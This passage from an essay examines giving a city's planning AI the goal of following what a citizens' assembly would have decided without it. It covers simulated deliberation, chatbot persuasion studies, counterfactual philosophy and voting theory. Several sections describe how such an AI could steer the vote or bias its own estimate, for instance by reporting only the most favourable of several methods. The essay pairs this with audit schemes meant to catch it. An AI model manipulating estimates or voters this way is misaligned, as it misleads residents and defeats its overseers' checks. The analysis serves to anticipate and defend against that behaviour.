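| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0% | 61.4% | 43.0% | 48.6% |

The real panel recommended resuming construction, but all six simulated panels ended with a majority for halting it. Averaging the models would not have helped, since their mean support for resuming after discussion was about 41%. Yet when asked directly what the real panel had recommended, all six models gave the correct answer.

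The monologue results suggest that the simulated discussions did not function like real ones. Most panels reached roughly the same position whether or not their members could see what the others had written. In a further test, the researchers gave each simulated citizen an argument against its current position and varied only the argument's label. With GPT-6-sol, 74.5% switched sides when the argument had no label, 33.5% when it was labeled "expert" and 18.1% when it was labeled "another participant". When it was labeled as the citizen's own previous statement, 92.6% switched.

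Part of the gap may come from how little the simulation contained. The summaries were a few sentences long, while the real panel had expert presentations, moderators and three days together. The models were fairly good at reproducing the order of groups: when two groups of real respondents clearly differed at the start, the simulated groups were in the same order in at least 17 of 21 comparisons. So the city may be able to use a simulation to learn that bus users are keener on rail than drivers are, but not yet to predict whether rail would win.

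Wali and Tayyab ran a similar test on *America in One Room*. They gave five models the participants' demographic profiles, asked the survey questions, supplied balanced briefings and asked again. GPT-5.1 played 526 participants on 72 questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash played 526 on 20 questions, and the other three models played 100 each on 20 questions. The sharpest differences came from five statements about supporters of the opposing party, such as "They just don't know enough". Agreement with them changed as follows, on the 0-to-10 scale:

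| Participants | Average change |
|---|---|
| Real people | −0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |

Wali and Tayyab conclude that GPT-5.1's simulated partisans became more hostile after reading balanced information, while real people became less hostile. They also report that three of the models moved in the same direction as real people, but five to seven times as far.

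The second conclusion needs a correction. Four of the statements are criticisms, but the fifth says the other side has good reasons, so agreeing with it is friendly. Real people's agreement with that statement rose by a full point, which raised their average and hid much of their softening. If the fifth item is reversed so that higher always means more hostile, the human change becomes −0.62, GPT-5.1's becomes +0.53 and Gemini's becomes −1.31. GPT-5.1 still changes in the wrong direction, but Gemini's change is about twice the human one instead of six times.

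The treatments differed too, because the models only read briefings while the human participants also met each other and heard from experts. Adding simulated discussion cut GPT-5.1's shift to +0.17 but made Gemini's overshoot much worse. Another result is harder to explain by this difference. When articles about pasta, gardening and chess replaced the political briefings, both GPT-5.1 and Gemini moved by −0.75. The simulated citizens grew friendlier towards political opponents without reading the political arguments, so they were not responding to those arguments.

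For the city, ordinary policy questions matter more than feelings about the other party. GPT-5.1 did better on the policy questions, but its answers still moved in the opposite direction from real people's on 12 of 47. An AI that used GPT-5.1 to predict the effect of a transport briefing would therefore run a considerable risk of getting even the direction wrong.

Most simulations also limit the answers imagined citizens can give. Ma, Cao and colleagues (2025) found in *Too Open for Opinion?* that only 11 of 53 studies included any free text. If offered roads or rail, members of a real assembly might ask for trams, but a simulated assembly can't do so if it has to pick one of the two options.

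### Using deliberative polls to judge an AI's influence

Hewitt and colleagues use deliberative polls to ask whether talking to an AI changes real people's opinions in the same way that deliberation did, rather than to simulate the participants. If it does, they argue, even people who disagree about which opinions are correct have some reason to think the AI's influence is beneficial.

In their experiment, 4,088 Americans considered policy proposals on subjects such as taxes, energy, voting and chatbots. The 65 proposals came from four earlier deliberative polls. Each participant rated a group of related proposals, talked to one of six language models and rated the proposals again. A randomly chosen quarter of participants talked about travel, and the rest discussed the proposals. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average. Participants' ratings then differed from their earlier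 ones by an average of 0.94 points out of 10 on the American political questions and 1.30 on the questions about chatbots.

The researchers found that the average change on each proposal was positively associated with the change in the original poll. If there were no real association, a result at least this strong would occur about 2% of the time for the political questions and 1% for the chatbot questions. They found no such association among people who had talked about travel, so merely using a chatbot or answering the survey twice doesn't explain it.

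The AI conversations did not reproduce every effect of deliberation. The gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points in the original polls but barely changed (+0.03) after the AI conversations. Opinions also became slightly more spread out, although the difference from the travel group was not statistically significant. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may tell users what they want to hear more than political opponents would, but did not test this.

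This result is more encouraging than the simulations, probably because real people did the reacting. It is some evidence against the fear that chatbots push people in arbitrary directions. But a small p-value does not mean the match is close, and agreement across 65 proposals is weak evidence about any one of them. An AI could move opinion as a deliberative poll would on 64 questions and still steer it on the one that sets the AI's own goal.

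Agreement with a poll also does not show that people changed their minds for the same reasons, or that the poll reached the right answer. Where an AI and a poll disagree, the AI may have supplied a fact that the poll's briefing left out. Polls also go out of date. Hewitt and colleagues excluded immigration because the relevant information had changed within a few years. They advise against training models to match the polls. A planning AI trained that way could learn to steer the members towards last year's poll result, and this would still be steering even if the result were a respectable one.

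### When the AI estimates its own goal

Any of these estimates can be wrong, whoever makes them. The problem is worse if the planning AI makes them itself, because its estimate of the vote then determines which mandate it has to pursue.

Suppose the city scores the plan against whichever mandate the AI estimates the assembly would have chosen, and the road mandate is again easier to score well on. The AI then gains as much from biasing its estimate towards roads as it did from swaying the vote, but now it only has to change its own calculation rather than persuade the members.

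The formula for a counterfactual goal seems to rule this out, since it doesn't include the AI's actual actions. An ideal AI with that goal would want an accurate estimate, because a road plan would fail the goal if the assembly would have chosen rail. But the city can't score a plan against a vote that never happened. It has to use an estimate, and if the estimate comes from the AI, training will reinforce whatever ways of estimating produce mandates that are easy to carry out.

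The AI wouldn't need to invent any data. Somebody has to choose which traits go into the statistical model, how long the briefing is and which language model plays the citizens, and several choices may be equally defensible. Suppose the true informed vote for roads is 47%, and ten reasonable methods each give an unbiased estimate with a standard error of four points. If their errors are independent, the highest of the ten estimates will be about 53% on average. An AI that reports only the highest estimate can claim a mandate for roads using a method that any reviewer might accept. In the Shin-Kori simulations, support for resuming construction ranged from 29% to 89%, depending on the choice of model and stage.

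An estimate can also favour the AI without any such selection. Jang and colleagues found that simulated discussions of their survey questions often reached much the same conclusion whatever views the participants started with, usually the one most of the simulated citizens had already favoured. If a language model leans towards roads, its simulated assembly may do so too. Checking against a second model helps only if its errors are different, and all six models missed the Shin-Kori result in the same direction.

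Persuasion at least leaves a briefing that other people can read, and members can complain about it or refuse to change their minds. No member can object to a biased estimate, because the assembly it misrepresents is imaginary.

The city can reduce the danger by having someone who gains nothing from either mandate make the estimate, and by fixing the method before anyone knows how well the AI could score. Wali and Tayyab recommend first running a small deliberative poll on the same subject, to see whether the simulation changes its answers as real people do. The city could also have the AI submit estimates on forty questions, then choose four by lot for real polls, so that the AI could not be careful only on the questions to be checked. If each poll has a margin of error of 6.2 points, the average of the four has a margin of about 3.1. A consistent bias of six points towards the easier mandates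 would probably show up, but a bias of two points could easily go unnoticed and still decide a close vote.

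## Whether a group's unmade decision is a fact

An estimate of how a group would have voted can be biased only if there is a right answer. Suppose the planning AI briefed the assembly, the members chose roads, and someone then claims that they would have chosen rail if the AI had been silent. Suppose also that 24 of the fifty members were set on rail and 24 on roads. The other two always vote alike and would have followed whichever speaker impressed them that morning. Without the briefing, one side would have won by 26 to 24, but nothing about the members before the meeting determines which.

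### When the nearest alternatives disagree

The standard theory of counterfactuals comes from the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis. Both compare possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have gone. Roughly, "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true when, among the worlds where A happens, C happens in those most similar to ours. Stalnaker and Lewis disagree about cases where several worlds tie for most similar.

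Lewis allows several worlds to be equally close, and counts the sentence as true only if C happens in all of them. In the 24–24 assembly, rail wins in some of the closest worlds and roads in others. So it is false that the assembly would have chosen rail and false that it would have chosen roads.

Stalnaker holds that exactly one world is the closest. Where our idea of similarity is too vague to pick it out, he considers every way of making the idea precise. Rail wins in the closest world on some of these and roads wins on others, so the claim that the assembly would have chosen rail is indeterminate, and so is the claim that it would have chosen roads. But one of the two claims is true on each of them, so it is true that either the assembly would have chosen rail or it would have chosen roads. Lewis rejects the general principle, called conditional excluded middle, that either C would have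 happened or C would not have happened.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles* gives arguments for and against Stalnaker's principle. Lewis's counterexample uses the French composer Bizet and the Italian composer Verdi. It doesn't seem true that Bizet would have been Italian if the two had been compatriots, or that Verdi would have been French, yet Stalnaker's principle requires one of these claims to be true. In Stalnaker's favour, most people say there is a 50% chance that an untossed fair coin would have landed heads if tossed. If "it would have landed heads" were false, the answer should be zero.

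The way people talk also favours Stalnaker. According to *Talking about worlds*, even Lewis concedes that it sounds contradictory to deny both "Bizet would have been Italian" and "Bizet would not have been Italian". Williamson (1988), in *Bivalence and subjunctive conditionals*, sides with Lewis and distinguishes denying that the assembly would have chosen rail from claiming that it would have chosen something else, which are easy to confuse.

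Suppose the AI is told to plan for rail if the assembly would have chosen rail, and for roads if it would have chosen roads. On Lewis's view neither condition holds, so the AI has no mandate, while on Stalnaker's view it has exactly one mandate but no fact determines which. The city has to add a rule for ties in either case. Under both theories, the AI can rely on whatever all the closest worlds share, such as a unanimous vote to keep the central station open.

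Lewis and Stalnaker also disagree about whether there is always a closest world, which affects how the city should word its baseline. Lewis asks how long a one-inch line would be if it were longer than an inch. Any extra length could be smaller, and so closer to the line's actual length, so he concludes that no world is the closest. An instruction to follow what the assembly would have decided if the AI had had "less influence" has the same problem. A world where the AI has a little less influence is always closer than one where it has much less, and the AI would still do nearly all of its steering there. Stalnaker replies that such tiny differences usually don't count towards similarity, but the city can avoid the problem by asking what the assembly would have decided if the AI had said nothing.

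### Chance and the word "would"

Hájek applies Lewis's verdict far more widely in *Most Counterfactuals are False*. His slogan is "chanciness undermines wouldiness". He argues that if a coin toss is a matter of chance, there is no particular way an untossed coin would have landed, even if the chance of tails is one in a million.

Hájek uses 100 million coin tosses to derive a contradiction from the obvious reply that a very high chance of an outcome is enough to say that it would happen. The same argument works for voters. Suppose each of 1,000 residents has an independent 99% chance of voting for rail.

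1. If a 99% chance is enough, the first resident would vote for rail, and so would the second, and so on through all 1,000.
2. It follows that all 1,000 would vote for rail.
3. But the chance of a unanimous vote is 0.99 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 0.004%.
4. The chance that somebody votes for roads is therefore about 99.996%. By the same rule, somebody would vote for roads.

Raising the threshold doesn't help, because a larger electorate brings the contradiction back. Hájek concludes that no chance short of certainty is enough. An AI that predicts each resident's vote and treats every likely vote as a fact will make the mistake in step 2.

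Hájek calls these claims false instead of indeterminate because it is definitely true that the coin might land tails, which is incompatible with the claim that it would land heads. He compares this to a case where two people argue over whether a bluish-green car is blue or green, and there may be no fact that settles their argument. He thinks two people who argue over how an untossed coin would have landed, by contrast, are both wrong.

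The step from "there would be a chance of tails" to "it could land tails" is questionable. *Kocurek on chance and would*, a commentary on a 2022 paper by Kocurek, strengthens the condition from "if the coin were tossed" to "if the coin were tossed and landed heads". There would still have been a chance of tails while the coin was in the air, but it would obviously have landed heads. So a chance of tails cannot by itself show that "it would land heads" is false.

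Hájek thinks most everyday counterfactuals are false but reasonable to assert. This makes his view much less troubling when 49 of the 50 members are committed to rail, since a transport plan doesn't need to distinguish near certainty from certainty. His argument matters much more for the two wavering members.

### What could make the claim true

Theologians had a similar dispute in the 1580s. Luis de Molina and other Jesuits held that God knows what every free person would choose in every possible situation, including situations that never arise, and they called this middle knowledge. "Free" here means that nothing causes the person to choose one way instead of the other. Adams (1977) argues in *Middle Knowledge and the Problem of Evil* that there are no such facts to know.

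One of his examples happens to be a group decision. In the Bible, David is in the city of Keilah and asks God whether its men would surrender him to Saul. God answers that they would, so David leaves and the men never have to decide. Adams looks for something that could have made the answer true:

- It cannot be the surrender itself, because there never was one.
- Logic does not guarantee that the men would surrender David if Saul besieged the city.
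- If earlier causes guaranteed it, the men would not have been free.
- They may have been cowardly and ungrateful, but free people sometimes act out of character.

Adams concludes that the men would *probably* have surrendered David, and that no stronger claim is true. This is the grounding objection, the view that claims about what free people would have done have nothing to make them true.

He doesn't think possible worlds help. The world most like ours in which David stays may be one where Saul never attacks, since the later history of Israel would then go much as it actually did. But that similarity has no bearing on what Saul would have done. The same problem arises with the planning AI. If the real assembly chose roads, a world where it also chose roads while the AI stayed silent will resemble ours in every street the city has since widened. If the AI counted this resemblance as closeness,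 its influence on the real decision would affect its judgment of what the assembly would have decided without it.

Defenders of middle knowledge have several replies. Craig (2001), in *Middle Knowledge, Truth-Makers, and the Grounding Objection*, quotes the philosopher Alvin Plantinga, who finds it clearer that some of these claims could be true than that every truth needs a ground. Craig adds that other truths seem to lack the kind of ground that critics demand. For example, no existing dinosaur makes it true that dinosaurs are extinct. He also points out that people constantly plan their lives around what others would do.

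The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Middle Knowledge* describes another reply, which compares unmade decisions with future ones. A claim about next month's vote may already be true, although nothing today makes it true. Hunt's *Middle knowledge* (1990) rejects the comparison because the two differ significantly. One clear difference is that next month's vote will take place, whereas the vote without the AI never will. The dispute is still open, and *Craig On The Grounding Objection To Middle Knowledge* (2004) maintains that Craig has not answered the objection.

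The city could avoid the objection by denying that people are free in this sense. If earlier causes determine every choice, a complete description of the world before the meeting determines the vote. But "the AI was silent" is not a complete description. The AI might have been silent because of a power cut that morning or a contract dispute in March, and the two wavering members might have voted one way in the first case and another way in the second. Even Craig accepts the conditional excluded middle only for a free choice in fully specified circumstances. He sees no reason to think there is a fact about whether a modern scholar would have scratched his head if the Jesuit Francisco Suárez had scratched his in 1582.

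Adams does allow that the city could be more confident in one type of case. Suppose a mayor accepts a bribe of $35,000. Adams agrees with Plantinga that the mayor would also have accepted $36,000. Adams thinks this is true because the mayor did accept the smaller bribe, and a larger one would not have made him less likely to accept. Similarly, if the AI's briefing pushed the members towards roads and they voted for rail anyway, they would still have voted for rail without it. The city would need to know that the briefing did push them towards roads, since heavy-handed persuasion can backfire.

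### A probability instead of a decision

As Adams says, a prudent man like David could act on what the men of Keilah would probably do, without knowing for certain. The AI's goal can likewise depend on how likely the group would have been to make each decision. Hájek (2025) proposes a similar change to the theory of counterfactuals, replacing the most similar worlds with conditional chances.

Suppose a city has a panel of 101 members, so that a two-way vote can't end in a tie. Without the AI, each member would have had a 0.55 chance of voting for rail, independently of the others. The probability that rail wins is the sum of the probabilities of 51, 52 and so on up to 101 votes:

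P(rail wins) = Σ_{k=51}^{101} C(101, k) × 0.55^k × 0.45^(101−k) ≈ 0.84

C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose which k members vote for rail. The probability that rail wins rises to about 0.999 with 1,001 voters, and with 10,001 a loss is practically impossible. A large group's decision can therefore be almost certain even though nobody can say how any one person would have voted.

This depends on the votes being independent. Suppose there is an even chance of a train drivers' strike in the week before the vote. Each member's chance of voting for rail is 0.45 if there is a strike and 0.55 if there isn't. Rail then wins with probability 0.16 if there is a strike and 0.84 if there isn't, so its overall chance of winning is 0.5. A larger electorate makes the result more certain once we know whether there is a strike, but until then rail's chance of winning stays at 0.5.

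The contrast is even clearer in the last column below, where each member's chance is 0.65 without a strike and 0.45 with one, but still 0.55 overall.

| Number of voters | Independent votes, chance 0.55 | Strike decides between 0.55 and 0.45 | Strike decides between 0.65 and 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 84% | 50% | 58% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 50% | 50% |
| 10,001 | Almost 100% | 50% | 50% |

In the last column, adding voters makes a rail victory less likely, because the result comes to depend only on the strike. Real voters read the same news and listen to the same leaders, so the result can be uncertain even in a large electorate. An AI that models residents one at a time and assumes their votes are independent will be much too confident.

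Under the earlier formula for a counterfactual goal, the AI advising the independent panel would give the rail mandate a weight of 0.84 and the road mandate 0.16. But as with the fair coin, an AI that maximises its expected score would favour the mandate that is easier to score well on. With the earlier scores of 10 for roads and 1 for rail, a road plan has an expected score of 0.16 × 10 = 1.6 and a rail plan 0.84 × 1 = 0.84, so the AI would build roads, although rail would very probably have won.

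The city could put the two scores on a comparable scale, tell the AI to follow the more likely mandate, or draw the mandate by lot using the two probabilities. Following the more likely mandate is the simplest, but a change in its probability from 49% to 51% changes the whole plan. Drawing by lot avoids this sudden change, but it has a 16% chance of giving the city the less likely mandate.

### Opinions that form when somebody asks

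So far, each member has had a definite chance of voting for rail. Some political scientists doubt that most people have opinions that such a chance could describe. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), Philip Converse studied Americans who had answered the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. One question was whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. The answers to it fitted a simple model in which a small group had stable opinions and everyone else answered as if at random.

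Christopher Achen replied in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975) that much of this instability came from vague survey questions. John Zaller took a position between the two in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), arguing that people hold many considerations, often conflicting, and answer from those that come to mind when they are asked.

Suppose a resident has three considerations in favour of rail and two against, and decides by the majority of whichever three come to mind. There are ten possible sets of three, and seven of them favour rail. If a front-page story brings one particular objection to mind, only six sets remain possible and three of them favour rail, so the resident's chance of supporting rail falls from 70% to 50%. The newspaper reaches thousands of residents on the same morning, so, like the strike, it turns a comfortable win for rail into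 an even contest.

There can be a fact about how someone would answer a question even if she has not formed an opinion on it. Sugar can be soluble without ever having been in water, and a resident can be disposed to answer "rail" to a question she has never considered. But that disposition is specific to a particular question and setting. "Should the city spend more on trains?" and "Should the city widen the ring road?" may bring different considerations to mind, and neither question is a better way to find out what she thought beforehand.

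### Three options and no stable majority

A group can lack a settled choice even if every member has one. Suppose the assembly adds trams to its options, and its fifty members rank them like this:

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | Roads | Rail | Trams |
| 17 | Rail | Trams | Roads |
| 16 | Trams | Roads | Rail |

Roads beats rail by 33 to 17, because the first and third groups both prefer it. Rail beats trams by 34 to 16, but trams beats roads by 33 to 17. Whichever mandate the assembly adopts, about two thirds of the members would prefer another. This is called a Condorcet cycle, after the eighteenth-century mathematician who described it.

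If the assembly first votes between two options and then puts the winner against the third, the order decides everything:

| First vote | Final vote | Mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Roads beats rail | Trams beats roads | Trams |
| Rail beats trams | Roads beats rail | Roads |
| Trams beats roads | Rail beats trams | Rail |

The option that enters last always wins, so the chair can choose the mandate by choosing the order.

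The result also depends on whether members look ahead. In the first row, they may realise that a victory for roads will lead to trams, whereas rail would beat trams. The first vote is then in effect a choice between trams and rail, which rail wins by 34 to 16. The same preferences and agenda therefore lead to trams if members vote honestly and to rail if they vote strategically.

In *Intransitivities in Multidimensional Voting Models* (1976), Richard McKelvey considered people who vote honestly and judge proposals on several matters at once, such as the budget and the route. He showed that unless some proposal can beat every other, which is rare in such cases, someone who controls the agenda can lead the voters from any proposal to any other through a series of majority votes. William Riker concluded in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982) that votes do not reveal a popular will. He thought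 elections are valuable mainly because they let people remove their rulers.

This conclusion may be too strong. Gerry Mackie argued in *Democracy Defended* (2003) that Riker's historical examples of cycles don't hold up and that harmful cycles are rare. Cycles also cannot arise if there are only two options, or if every member ranks the options by how close they are to their own preferred point on the same scale, such as cost. The city's choice between roads and rail cannot produce a cycle because it has only two options, although someone had to exclude trams to make it so.

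Different voting rules can disagree even without a cycle. Revel and Pénigaud give an example with seven voters. In the city's terms, four rank the options roads, rail, trams, two rank them rail, trams, roads, and one ranks them trams, rail, roads. Roads wins an ordinary vote with a majority of first choices. Under the Borda count, which gives two points for a first choice and one for a second, rail beats roads by 9 points to 8. Supporters of either rule can say that theirs better reflects the group's will, since the ordinary vote favors majority support and the Borda count favors broad support.

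### Representatives who shape the will they describe

An AI that reports what an assembly would have decided is claiming to speak for the assembly. Michael Saward argues in *The Representative Claim* (2010) that people who speak for a group also portray it in a particular way, and that its members may accept or reject that portrayal. A party leader who says "commuters want rail" is inviting people who drive to work to think of themselves as commuters. Lisa Disch argues in *Toward a Mobilization Conception of Democratic Representation* (2011) that citizens form many of their preferences in response to such appeals, so representatives cannot simply pass on wishes that people already had.

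The absence counterfactual leaves these appeals in place, so party leaders would have partly shaped the imagined assembly's wishes. The AI's claim to speak for the members also makes its estimate harder to check. If the AI announces that the members would have chosen rail, some may come to favour it because of the announcement, and a later poll could then seem to confirm the estimate.

Revel and Pénigaud combine the doubts about preferences and voting rules. They also consider how a vote is held. A secret ballot protects members from pressure, while a public vote lets residents hold them to account. Suppose 28 members would support rail in public, but five of them represent districts full of train commuters and privately prefer roads. Rail would win a public vote 28 to 22, but roads would win a secret ballot 27 to 23. Revel and Pénigaud ask which of two such results would be the real collective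 will, and answer that the will has no form apart from the procedure.

In their terms, a reasonable representation of what a group would have decided responds to real changes in what people want, and can be mistaken. So some accounts can be worse than others, and there can be some facts about the decision. If every member came to prefer rail, an account that still reported a majority for roads would be wrong under any sensible voting procedure.

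### What naming the procedure settles

A defender of counterfactual goals can respond by adding the missing details to the claim: "Had the AI been silent, the assembly would have chosen rail over roads in a secret majority vote on 12 June, after reading the staff papers and hearing the engineers first." This settles whether to use the Borda count or an ordinary vote, and whether the vote is public or secret. It also rules out a cycle, because there are only two options. An assembly's own rules may supply many of these details, but an electorate that has never held a referendum on transport may have no such rules.

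Some of the indeterminacy remains because people's choices are still open. The two wavering members could go either way, and a strike may or may not happen. The rules may also leave a choice to the chair. If the assembly is choosing between roads, rail and trams, and the chair is equally likely to use any of the three agendas, each mandate has a one-in-three chance even though every member's ranking is fixed. Probabilities can represent this kind of indeterminacy because they describe how the members and the chair were disposed to act.

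A probability can represent how likely the chair is to pick a certain agenda, but not which procedure is right, such as whether a secret ballot is the right test of what the members want. The AI could average the results of several procedures, but somebody would have to choose the weights. Because five members vote differently in public, the mandate would go to roads if the secret ballot had more weight and to rail if the public vote did. No fact about the members' votes could show which weighting was correct.

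## When the AI is the public's main source of information

Even if the city names the voting procedure down to the ballot paper and the date, it still has to work out what the voters would have known and cared about on that day. The fifty members of its assembly had staff papers to fall back on if the planning AI said nothing. An electorate that gets most of its news, explanations and fact-checks from an AI may have no such fallback. The absence counterfactual then faces this argument:

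1. What a group would have decided depends on its members' dispositions (what they care about, whom they believe, how they weigh evidence) and on the information they would have received.
2. Removing the group's main source of information removes much of both.
3. Someone who says "without the AI" has not yet said what would take their place.
4. Different replacements would lead to different decisions.
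5. So "what the group would have decided without the AI" picks out no single decision.

The argument depends on the claim that different replacements lead to different decisions. If every replacement produced the same vote, nobody would have to choose between them.

Decisions depend on both dispositions and information, to varying degrees. A resident who has voted for every rail proposal since 1990 will probably vote for the next one whatever she reads. In a city of such residents, there is a definite answer to how they would have voted without the AI, even if all their information had been different. The argument matters for questions on which people have no settled habit.

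### How much people rely on chatbots today

No large electorate seems to get most of its information from AI yet. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% in a year across the countries it surveyed, but only 1% of people call AI their main source. Most of the growth came from parts of Asia, Africa, Latin America, and southern and eastern Europe. Press Gazette notes that use did not rise in the UK or the US.

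Few Americans relied mainly on chatbots for the results of the November 2026 midterm elections. In Pew Research Center's *How Americans Followed the 2026 Midterm Results* (2026), 1% of adults named chatbots as their main source, while 29% named television. Even among adults under 30, only 2% named chatbots.

More people asked a chatbot before they voted, though survey estimates of how many vary. In Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026), 8% of adults said in mid-October that they were doing so. Of those, 40% wanted suggestions for how to vote, which is about 3% of all adults. Lebanon24's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صناديق الاقتراع الأميركية* ("AI enters American ballot boxes") describes a study in which 25% had used chatbots to learn about candidates, up from 14% two weeks earlier. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026)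 covers the broader use of chatbots to learn about politics. About 56% of adults said they never use them this way, so up to 44% may do so at least occasionally.

People can also read AI text without choosing to. caucusai's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* reports that 15% of voters planned to seek political information from chatbots, but far more were likely to see AI-written political information in the summaries Google places above its search results. Some of the 14% who told Pew they mainly learned the midterm results from a search engine may have read such a summary and not counted it as AI. However, Google turns the summaries off for some searches about breaking news.

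So most electorates are not in the situation described in the argument, though some groups are closer to it than others. The Reuters Institute found that 17% of its youngest respondents use chatbots for news every week, compared with 5% of its oldest.

Chatbots may already affect whom people believe more than these shares suggest. Of the Americans who used them for election information, 71% were checking things they had heard or read elsewhere. Marketplace's *Voters weigh doing their election homework with AI* (2026) describes a man in San Diego who pastes controversial stories about candidates into a chatbot and asks whether it can verify them. Suppose a resident does this for ten years and comes to think that one local paper is careless and the other reliable. If the AI disappears, she will still read both papers with those opinions. To remove the AI's influence, somebody would also have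 to decide what she would otherwise have thought of the papers.

A defender of the counterfactual can reply that people without a chatbot could still get the same information elsewhere. Chatbots take much of their news from newspapers, which people could read themselves. This is a good reply for now, because many people who use chatbots for news already have other sources. The Reuters Institute found that 18% of the most intensive news consumers use chatbots for news, compared with only 7% of people who get news once a day.

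The reply gets weaker if the AI drives the other sources out of business. Publishers fear that people who get an answer from a chatbot will not visit the site that published the reporting. There isn't much evidence of this in the Reuters Institute's data. In 27 countries, about 9% of respondents used chatbots for news, and a little under half of those users (4% of all respondents) said they always or often clicked through to the original source. But if the city's last newspaper closed, the residents could not go back to it when somebody switched the AI off.

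### What would fill the gap

People rarely spell out every detail of a counterfactual. If someone says, "She would have been late if the bridge had been closed", listeners assume she would have taken the next-best road she knew. In the same way, residents who lost the AI would turn to whatever source they found most convenient. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, says in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that it is important to think about the alternative to AI, since most voters won't spend hours in the county clerk's office. A year earlier, he would have told voters to rely on an internet search, but he thinks the AI tools are becoming more accurate.

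If the AI were unavailable only for next week's vote, there would probably be a fact about where each resident would look instead. That fact becomes harder to find the longer the imagined absence lasts. If the city had gone without AI for fifteen years, somebody might have started another newspaper, or a video platform might have taken over local news. The outcome would have depended on investments and laws that nobody ever had reason to make. Choosing one of the baselines described earlier sets when the absence begins, but it doesn't determine what would have happened during those fifteen years.

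It is also hard to say exactly what the city would be removing, because a chatbot does not give everyone the same information. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026) reports preliminary results from a Princeton study of 167 ChatGPT users in five states, who put the same election questions through their own accounts with the memory feature on and off. Memory changed the political slant of the answers by 0.16 standard deviations beyond the usual variation between runs. There was weaker evidence that it moved the answers towards the user's own party (0.08 standard deviations, p = 0.07).

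The answers also changed over time. Before the election, 78% of the answers to requests for voting advice cited Democracy Works, an official source of voting information, but a week afterwards none did. ChatGPT also named the candidate who best matched a user's priority more often after the election (34 of 616 answers) than before it (2 of 576). So imagining what residents would have decided without ChatGPT means removing slightly different answers for each of them, and different answers in November than in October.

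Replacing the AI with another one would not solve the problem either. Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة أميركية* ("An American study") describes a Yale experiment with about 2,500 regular chatbot users. After people shared their political views, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79% of conversations and Claude in 40%.

### Whether the replacement would change the vote

The best objection to the argument may be that none of this affects how people vote. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* reviews the 2024 elections and concludes that people have overestimated AI's influence on the results. Campaigns struggle to reach the voters they want, and mass persuasion is difficult with any tool.

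Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 US Election*, came close to testing an absence counterfactual experimentally. For six weeks before the presidential election, they removed political advertisements from the feeds of a randomly chosen group of users. They found no detectable effect on what people knew, how they rated the candidates or whether they voted. If removing an AI had as little effect, the public would make the same decision whatever replaced it, and "without the AI" would pick out a single decision after all.

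Conversations with chatbots seem to change people's views more than advertisements do. In the experiment by Hewitt and colleagues, 44% of the people who discussed policy with a chatbot said their views had changed. Their views on political questions shifted by an average of about one point out of 10, but this overstates the effect on a vote because many of the individual changes cancel out. But nobody had told these chatbots to persuade anyone, and the researchers describe the changes as modest compared with those in studies where chatbots were told to persuade.

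The six chatbots in this experiment had similar effects. They differed significantly on only one of twelve topics, and that difference was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. This is some support for the view that replacing one AI with another would not change the vote, although chatbots in the Yale experiment differed greatly in how readily they recommended candidates.

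The two experiments are compatible. A voter choosing between two familiar parties has loyalties that an advertisement won't shift, while someone asked about a carbon target or a tax credit may not have thought about it before. The claim that the replacement matters is therefore weakest for a national election and stronger for an unfamiliar policy question, the kind a city would ask its residents to settle for a planning AI. Both experiments left all of people's other sources in place, so neither tested what happens when a main source disappears for years.

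### A wrong figure

How much the argument proves depends on how heavily people rely on the AI. Suppose first that the residents vote on roads or rail, and that the AI's only contribution was to tell some of them, mistakenly, that the rail line would cost 900 million when the published budget is 600 million.

Without the mistake, these residents would have seen the right figure or no figure. Everything else about them stays the same, so there is usually a fact about how they would have voted. That fact may be hard to discover if the vote was close, but the city can at least tell them the right figure and ask again.

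Some AI mistakes can keep people from voting without changing their opinions. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports on tests of seven chatbot and AI search services in October 2026. Of their answers about how to vote, 13.9% were outdated or wrong, and 5.9% contained an error that could mislead a voter. One answer gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. A resident who missed the deadline because she trusted that answer may have known for months how she would vote, which would make the absence counterfactual about as clear as it can be in her case.

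### A news summary for a third of the voters

Suppose that 300 of the city's 900 voters get their local news from the AI's daily summary. Of the other 600, 318 vote for rail. The table shows what happens if all 300 would have turned to the same news source without the summary.

| What the 300 rely on | Their votes for rail | Total votes for rail | Mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's summary, as now | 120 | 438 | Roads |
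| The local newspaper | 159 | 477 | Rail |
| Short videos | 126 | 444 | Roads |
| No local news | 135 | 453 | Rail |

In practice they would choose different replacements. If a hundred chose each one and voted in the proportions above, rail would get about 458 votes and win. If 240 chose the videos and the rest divided equally among the other replacements, rail would get about 448 and lose.

If the AI has been writing the summary for only a year or two, there is a fact about how this vote would have gone without the summary, but no one can find out what it is. Each of the 300 has other apps on her phone and remembers how she followed the news before, so there is probably a particular way she would have followed it. The city could ask them, but people are not very good at predicting their own habits, and an error of a few dozen people would change the mandate. As in any close vote, there may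 still be a handful of waverers for whom there is no fact about how they would have voted.

### A generation the AI taught

Once the AI has shaped the habits that people would fall back on without it, there is no longer a fact about what they would have decided on their own. Suppose AI tutors taught everyone in the city under forty. Besides history and arithmetic, they taught their pupils how to judge an argument and when to trust an expert.

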